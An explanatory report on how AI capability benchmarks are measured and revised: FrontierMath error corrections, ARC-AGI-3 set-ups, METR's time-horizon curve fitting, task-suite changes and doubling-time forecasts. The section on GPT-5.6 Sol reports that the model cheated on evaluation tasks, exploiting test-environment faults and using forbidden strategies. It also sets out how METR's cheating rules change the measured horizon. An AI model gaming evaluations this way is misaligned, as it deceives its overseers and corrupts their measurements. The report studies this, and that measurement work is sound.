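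Epoch AI first estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems contained an error. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, the share was 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 problems corrected and seven removed from that tier, leaving 43. Two of these are public and normally excluded from scoring, so scores are based on 48 problems before the revision and 41 after it. Astra's score of 97.6% means that it solved 40 of the 41.

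Epoch rescored a selection of notable models, including recent Claude Opus models, and found that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws partly on secondary leaderboards, gives before-and-after scores for two systems. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%, and Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to 75.6%, although its earlier run did not have the computing limits that applied to other models.

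The formula for removing impossible tasks gives a rough estimate of the revision's effect. Up to 19 of the 48 old problems had errors, which leaves as few as 29 sound ones. If no model could get credit for a flawed problem, and the corrected problems are about as hard as the sound ones, the revision would multiply every score by 48/29, or about 1.66. The two systems' scores rose by factors of 2.05 and 1.58. Both are compatible with the estimate, because with so few problems each score has a standard error of about 7 points.

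Applying the factor of 1.66 fills in the two results that are missing from the published trend:

| | Old Tier 4 (48 problems) | Revised Tier 4 (41 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, July 2025 | about 5% | about 8% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | about 59% (estimate) | 97.6% |

On the revised problems, the record would have risen from 8% to 97.6%, so the revision explains only about 3 of the 93 points in the reported rise. On the old problems, the record would have risen from 5% to 59%, so the revision explains about 39 points. Measured as a ratio, the revision's share is the same whichever set is used. The reported score grew about twentyfold. The revision accounts for a factor of 1.66, and better systems, together with any changes in how Epoch ran them, account for a factor of about 12. Even if the revision actually doubled scores, as it did for GPT-5.5, most of the growth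 would still come from these other sources.

The scores within each version support this without any estimate. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the old problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*), followed by GPT-5.2 Pro at 31% (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro at 38% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised problems in June, and Astra later scored 97.6%. Only the increase from 38% to 88% spans the revision, and part of it is also real, since GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the revised problems, 13 points less than Fable 5 (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*).

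Smaller changes had already affected the old series. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold and reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In January 2026 it corrected the wording of one Tier 4 problem and retested only models that had scored above 10%. Rerunning only the strongest models can make a trend steeper, because any gains weaker models would have made go unrecorded. The effect here is probably small, since one problem is worth 2 points and older models had less to gain from the larger budget, which Epoch introduced because models were increasingly running out of tokens. The starting point is also uncertain, because eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts ran into connection errors when it scored 2% in July 2025, and Epoch generally counted such attempts as failures.

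OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 old problems and their solutions, which raises a separate concern about leaks. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, whereas a leak would have raised its score on the 28. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant. If it had reported only the withheld problems, which would have been defensible, the headline score would have been 55% instead of 38%.

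Before the audit, the flawed problems also made the test's limits look like the models' limits. Epoch AI once counted every FrontierMath problem that any model had solved in any run, which came to 57% of the problems. It guessed that the share would stay below 70% even if all those models were run repeatedly. The later audit left 58% of the problems unchanged. The similarity between 57% and 58% may be partly coincidence, but the models may well have been closer to solving all the solvable problems than they appeared.

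### When a harder test lowers the score

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom introduce a much harder benchmark under the FrontierMath name. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. A chart labelled "best FrontierMath score" would therefore show a fall from 97.6% to 3%, even though the same model got both scores.

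The low score partly results from how Bloom chose the problems. Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems has 1,217 entries, of which 652 were unsolved when Epoch AI announced the benchmark, and Bloom selected the 68 from those. Problems that AI systems had already solved were ineligible. This makes sense for a test of what AI can do next, but it removes all earlier successes from the count. An overlap run would not help much here either, because if older models all score zero, the new test cannot show how much they differed.

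ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, has also changed its type of task. Earlier versions used static puzzles with coloured grids, while ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, so a lower score on it need not mean a weaker model. Scores also depend on the testing set-up. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Buntz (2026) in *R&D World*, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard testing software, which is the same for every provider, and needed a custom adapter to get a near-perfect result. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's standard score would add 37 points to Astra's apparent lead.

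## How the time horizon of AI agents is calculated

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon partly because scores on an old benchmark and its harder successor do not share a scale. The time horizon puts every model on one scale of human working time, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. The drawback is that analysts estimate a horizon with a statistical model instead of observing it directly, so it depends on how they fit a curve as well as on the tasks and the success rule.

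### From tasks to pass rates

METR's suite grew from 170 tasks in the original paper to 228 in January 2026. The current tasks come from three collections. The 66 shortest are single steps of software work that take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks such as fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) or speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). The other five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, each counted as eight hours long.

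To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one attempt succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR used about eight runs per task in the original paper and now says it launches six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a continuous score, METR sets a pass threshold meant to represent human performance. For HCAST, the threshold is the target that the human participants had to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Software and staff flag runs that may have involved cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them.

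### The curve

For each AI model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the task's human time, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fit estimates two numbers, h and β. The formula can be rewritten as odds of success = (h/t)^β, where t is the task's length. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β = 1, the odds of success on a task twice as long as h are one to two, or a 33% chance.

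METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate p, by the formula h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80% this becomes h(1/4)^(1/β).

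For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's estimates of GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 25 minutes to 137 is 0.18, which requires a β of about 0.81. With that β, the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. It does not use release dates to estimate the horizons themselves. In the original paper, the estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

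### 50% or 80%

The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate makes little difference to the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

The choice of success threshold can greatly affect how two models compare. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The 50% horizon is 111% longer than GPT-5's, but the 80% horizon is only 8% longer. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.58, so Opus 4.5 has a flatter curve than GPT-5, and the curves cross at around 20 minutes. Taken literally, they predict that the newer model is slightly less reliable on tasks shorter than that.

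This may be due more to the curve than to Opus 4.5. Thomas Kwa explains in METR's note on the measure's limits that the curve's two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

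Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR has no data that could support that figure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

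### Horizon and running time

The hours in a 12-hour time horizon are the time a person would need to do the work. People often take the figure to mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours, but METR rejects this reading in its explanations, as does *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up.

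A long running time does not imply a long horizon either. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. An agent could spend days on such a list without showing that it can do a task that takes a person more than an hour. A chart that put a company's claim about how long its agent ran next to METR's horizons would therefore mix two different quantities, although both are measured in units of time.

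An agent is predicted to fail half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, so the horizon is not the length of task that someone can safely hand over. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### The regularisation correction

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code applied a penalty that grew with the square of β when fitting each curve. This is regularisation, a standard technique for keeping a fit away from extreme values, but the strength of the penalty was a mistake. Alexander Barry explains in a March 2026 note for METR that it made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones.

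The effects are opposite because most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon and longer than a weak model's. Suppose the data fix a strong model's success rate on one-hour tasks at 80%. Flattening the curve from β = 1 to β = 0.8 then raises its horizon from 4 hours to about 5 hours 40 minutes. If the data instead fix a weak model's rate on one-hour tasks at 20%, the same flattening lowers its horizon from 15 minutes to just under 11. Real fits do not hold one point fixed like this, but the horizons move in the same directions. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the horizons of old and new models and made progress look too fast.

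The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That matters for a single model's figure, but much less for the trend. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's is about 12 hours, a difference of seven and a half doublings. A 20% cut removes a third of one doubling. Before the correction, the doubling time between those two models would have been about 4% too short, and any error in GPT-4's estimate would have added a little more.

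METR recalculated its older results, so its own chart remained consistent. But a reader who wrote down Opus 4.6's horizon when METR added it on 20 February and GPT-5.4's when METR added it on 10 April would have two figures with the same name but from different fits.

### Other reasonable choices

The penalty was an error. Barry also tried changes that would have been defensible from the start, focusing mostly on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. The table gives that model's results, some of which are approximate because Barry reports them only as percentage changes.

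| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks and one slope | about 5 h 45 min | about 1 h 5 min |
| Perfect scores on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |

Barry fitted about ten alternatives to METR's standard logistic curve, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope, β, for all models predicted best. METR's standard method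 estimates a separate β for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information.

This evidence favors a horizon closer to 8 hours than to 12 for Opus 4.6. Using a single slope β for all models would also make each model's 80% horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β), the same fraction of its 50% horizon, h. The 50% and 80% trends would then agree by construction, so their agreement would no longer provide a check.

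There is no consensus on whether the 80% horizons are too high or too low. Most of Barry's alternatives raise them, while *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that they were already about ten times too high.

**Public tasks.** The statements and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving these tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. At METR's 131-day doubling time, a 40% cut equals about three months of progress.

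Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100% on four tasks on which Opus 4.5 had scored between 0% and 50%. The evidence that these tasks leaked into training is weak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry's explanation is that a few long tasks can move the horizon of a model near the top of the range. If so, 12 hours and 7 hours are estimates for two slightly different sets of tasks, and neither is the single correct figure.

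**Failures on easy tasks.** For the last row of the table, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results are strictly better than its real performance.

A few careless mistakes on very short tasks can lengthen the estimated time horizon, because the fit penalizes each failure by the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to it. If the curve gave a 50% chance of success, the penalty for a failure is 0.69. If it gave 99.9%, the penalty is 6.9, ten times as much. A few such failures are enough to make a flatter curve fit better than a steep one. The curve cannot flatten at only one end, so it also falls more slowly among the long tasks and reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so there is little data at that end to pull the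 curve back down.

Of the models Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower time horizon in this test, probably because it was closest to the upper limit of the suite's task lengths. But the newest model in a series will usually be the closest to that limit. A successor that was equally good at long tasks and no longer failed short ones could therefore appear to be less capable than its predecessor.

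### How much this matters for the trend

All of these estimates fall within the uncertainty METR already reports. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the suite has so few very long tasks.

Much of this uncertainty is common to all the models, so it affects the level of the trend more than its slope. Using the lowest figure in the table, 5 hours 45 minutes, would remove only one of the seven and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Errors in human times seem to have a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that they could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation tested.

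Claims about short periods are more sensitive to the analysis choices. One doubling accounts for most of the difference in time horizon between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours. A claim that progress sped up in early 2026 therefore depends heavily on these choices, whereas a claim about the years since GPT-4 does not.

The problem grows as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. When METR (2026) released the enlarged suite, it acknowledged that the latest models failed few of its tasks. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* projects METR's trend forward and follows METR's rule of excluding models above 16 hours from the fitted line. The rule is sensible given the noise, but removing only the highest results could hide an acceleration. By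 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Are equal multiples equal gains?

A straight line on METR's chart suggests that every doubling of the time horizon is the same amount of progress. This assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests that assumption.

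They used METR's public results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Their baseline was the single-slope curve that had done best in Barry's tests. They then replaced log t in the formula with f(log t), where f is a function that can bend but never decrease. The data determine the shape of f, which is the same for all the AI models. This function converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI.

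Model 2, a more elaborate version, also gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the value f predicts, and allows for similarities between tasks from the same family and between repeated runs. In the data, 83% of the sets of runs by one AI on one task were all passes or all failures, while the baseline predicts about 60% if runs are independent. Six runs of the same task therefore provide much less information than runs of six different tasks.

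Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their statistical models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain is concentrated in AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the new and old curves are nearly the same, so this work does not settle how long the horizon of a model like Opus 4.6 is.

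The main finding is that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that METR's tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for an AI than those that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. A small improvement in a model, or a small measurement error, can move its horizon across most of the flat range.

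This could be a quirk of the task suite more than a fact about software work. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed another irregularity, a jump in success rates between tasks shorter than a minute and longer ones, which come from different collections.

The finding does not put a large kink in METR's trend, because METR's method assumes a straight line and uses each model's results across the whole suite, which smooths over the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates a general ability for each AI without converting it into time. After rescaling, those abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but people care about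 the chart because of its labels. They also warn that the same relationship may not hold for tasks longer than those in the current suite. If METR added week-long tasks and f turned out to be flat or steep there, a doubling would mean something different, even though the formula had not changed.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

The largest effect of any single choice came from the success rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

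| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same set of runs by one model. At a doubling time of 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress.

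The gap is so large because the curve falls to 50% only if there are enough failures on long tasks, and the suite has few long tasks. Counting some of those failures as successes moves the crossing point far beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks and the curve is extrapolated. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

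METR wants to know how often the model could have solved the tasks legitimately, and none of the three rules measures this. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low a figure, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding attempts that involved cheating would bias the result if the model cheated more on the tasks it found hardest. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

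The usual rule still makes sense for comparing models that cheat at similar rates, but these models did not. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and behind Claude Mythos. On a chart, this would look like a pause in OpenAI's progress, but it may only reflect a greater tendency to cheat. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The measured horizon also depends on how much of the cheating METR's reviewers catch. If OpenAI's next model were no more capable but cheated less, its horizon under the usual rule would probably rise.

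## Revisions to the time-horizon tasks and the doubling time

METR released the first version of its time-horizon series in March 2025, Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, and an update called TH2, which added much longer tasks, in November 2026. The definition of a time horizon stayed the same from the first version to 1.1, but METR's estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from 89 to 207 days, depending on the version and on which models the trend includes.

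### The first version

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the series, which showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. According to the post, it was unclear how this growth corresponded to real-world effects.

METR kept testing new models on the same 170 tasks until November 2025. With those models included, the doubling time was 196 days, shorter than the 207 days in the original paper. The tasks had not changed, so the difference presumably comes from the newer models.

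The most recent data showed signs of a larger speed-up. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. These figures all come from the old tasks, so the later revision did not cause the acceleration.

### What METR changed in January 2026

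For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total to 228. The new tasks passed METR's quality checks after the original paper, and all came from HCAST, the collection of software tasks that already supplied most of the suite. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), HCAST contains 189 tasks, of which the first version of the suite used 97.

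METR generally removed or altered a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or an agent could easily cheat on it. Of the 53 altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long a human takes, and 13 got both. The remaining 102 tasks from the first version are unchanged and make up 45% of the new suite.

The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. These additions narrowed the uncertainty ranges for strong models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the old tasks and 2.3 times with the new ones.

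METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. It could no longer get access to some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the agent software. METR also skipped models that had been far from the best when they came out, since they would hardly affect the trend. These are the published old and new horizons of seven models:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
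|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision shortened the measured time horizons of both versions of GPT-4 and lengthened those of all five models from 2025. The November version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March version's on the old tasks, but only 3% longer on the new ones.

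METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. The pattern in the table would arise if the added short tasks were harder for AI than their length suggests and the added long tasks were easier. The scale may also have contributed. All four GPT-4 estimates lie between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that task length makes little difference to difficulty for AI in that range. A small change in which tasks a model solves could therefore change its horizon a lot.

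### The change of software

METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. It had built the old program, Vivaria, in-house in 2023. The new one, Inspect, is an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see whether the switch mattered, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs and three models on the new tasks with both. Three models therefore have results for every combination of tasks and software (horizons in minutes):

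| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better, in the statistical sense, under Vivaria. METR suspects that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse under Vivaria, with a time horizon of 122 minutes instead of 164, but both estimates are so uncertain that the difference may be noise. On the new tasks, the software made very little difference.

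METR concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in horizons. The figures in the table suggest that it also accounts for the smaller share of the change in the trend. With the old tasks and software, o3's horizon is about 10 times GPT-4o's. The ratio rises to 13 with only the new software, 19 with only the new tasks, and 24 with both. On a logarithmic scale, the software contributes a little over a quarter of the increase and the tasks contribute the rest. These shares are approximate, partly because METR rounded GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks to whole minutes.

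The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception within version 1.1 because METR tested it on the new tasks with Vivaria rather than Inspect, before OpenAI retired the model. If Inspect had affected its results as it did GPT-4o's, its horizon would have been even shorter and the new trend slightly steeper.

### Three doubling times, before and after

METR calculated the doubling time over three periods. The yearly growth factors in this table follow from the doubling times:

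| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, old version | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× | 17× |

METR describes progress in the middle row as "20% more rapid". The doubling time is about 21% shorter, but the growth rate is the inverse of the doubling time, so it rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings per year.

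The new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old version's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but the 34-day gap between the two estimates may still be more than chance would produce. METR points out that the interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share many tasks. Overlapping sets should normally give closer results than unrelated ones.

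The top row is also weaker evidence of stability than it appears. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both trends start from the same old horizons. Lowering GPT-4's horizon while leaving those three unchanged reduces the measured growth before 2023 and increases it afterwards. Total growth stays about the same, but METR found that the points fit a straight line slightly less well. If METR had been able to retest the three early models and their horizons had fallen too, the doubling time since 2019 would have become shorter.

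### A check with two models

A calculation with only two models shows where the extra growth comes from. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 986 days later. The doubling time between them is

D = 986 / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

With the old values, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes, doubling 5.74 times, or once every 172 days. With the new values, it rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, doubling 6.51 times, or once every 151 days.

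About four-fifths of the additional growth comes from the revision to GPT-4, the older of the two models. Its horizon fell by less than two minutes, but that was more than a third of its previous value. The other fifth comes from Opus 4.5, whose horizon rose by 31 minutes, or 11%.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on which two models are compared. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the revision shortens the doubling time from 159 days to 109, a reduction of 32% instead of 12%. METR's figure of 21% lies between the two because its trend uses more models.

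The same method helps explain why the trend since 2024 is so much steeper than the trend since 2023, which includes the slow year before 2024. On the old tasks, the time horizon less than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out 14 months later. It then doubled five times in the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, or once every 113 days.

### "Tenfold a year"

METR said that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and that the new tasks reflected a slightly different underlying trend. Some commentators went further and took the revision as confirmation that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, which would halve the original doubling time of seven months.

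Growth may well have been tenfold in a year, which means doubling every 110 days, but the old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024. Most of the contrast with the seven-month doubling time comes from looking at a shorter and more recent period. Going from 196 days (old version, since 2019) to 89 days (version 1.1, since 2024) raises the growth rate by a factor of 2.2. The change of period accounts for a factor of 1.8 and the revision for 1.23, or about a quarter of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

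The revision accounts for a larger share of the acceleration in the trend since 2023. The doubling time falls from 196 days to 131, which raises the growth rate by half, and more than half of that increase comes from the new tasks rather than the change of period. In METR's other recent trend, the new tasks account for about a quarter of the acceleration.

Other measures also provide some support for a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. It finds none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, though that test has too little early data to detect a change reliably. Epoch AI adds that computers can easily check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes these fields good targets for training. The speed-up may therefore be real but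 limited to certain fields.

News coverage rarely specifies the period or version behind a doubling time. In February 2026, a month after the revision, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) said that the original plot had shown a doubling every four months. The original headline figure was seven months, while four months is close to version 1.1's estimate for models since 2023. Anyone who read both articles could conclude that progress had nearly doubled in speed between February and November, although METR had published both figures by January.

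When its time horizon doubles, an agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks twice as long as before, but it is not necessarily twice as useful or reliable.

### What the choice does to a forecast

On 14 January 2026, shortly before the revision, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th percentile was 40 hours.

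The same extrapolation is easy to repeat with METR's other doubling times, starting each time from Opus 4.5's horizon in the relevant version:

| Trend used | Horizon at end of 2026, old version | Horizon at end of 2026, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

The revision barely changes the first forecast but doubles the last. The choice of period matters even more, changing the forecast by a factor of about three in the old version and nearly six in version 1.1. These are simple projections from one model and don't account for its measurement error, but they show how widely forecasts based on METR's own trend estimates can differ.

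### The 16-hour limit

Version 1.1 could not have tested any of those forecasts, because they are all above 16 hours, where METR warns that measurements are unreliable. METR added this warning on 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, it would pass 16 hours in June 2026, about seven months after that model's release. Doubling the number of long tasks had therefore delayed saturation by only a few months.

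Even below the limit, the chart did not include all of the strongest models. As of May, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon, and it warned readers not to assume its coverage was comprehensive. Leaving out a model can make a trend look flatter or steeper, as changing a task can.

The values can also change without a new version number. When METR corrected a curve-fitting error in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell, but the series kept the name Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling times of 131 and 89 days predate that correction.

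### TH2 and tasks that require judgement

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

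METR rates tasks on 16 features that make work "messy". The average task in the earlier suite had only 3.2 of them, and none had more than eight, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The tasks had a clear scope, needed little outside context and were scored automatically. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on the messier tasks.

Two of the judgement-heavy tasks in the update relate to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

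A count of useful designs shows no improvement, but METR's graded ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Either the bar is set below real usefulness, or the two results cover different sets of designs. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

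OpenAI found a similar gap that month. Its models did less well on real tasks that employees assigned than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret this. Progress on checkable tasks may carry over only partly to other work, or it may carry over with a delay. Comparing scores at one point in time cannot distinguish these explanations, because scores on the harder work would be lower today in either case.

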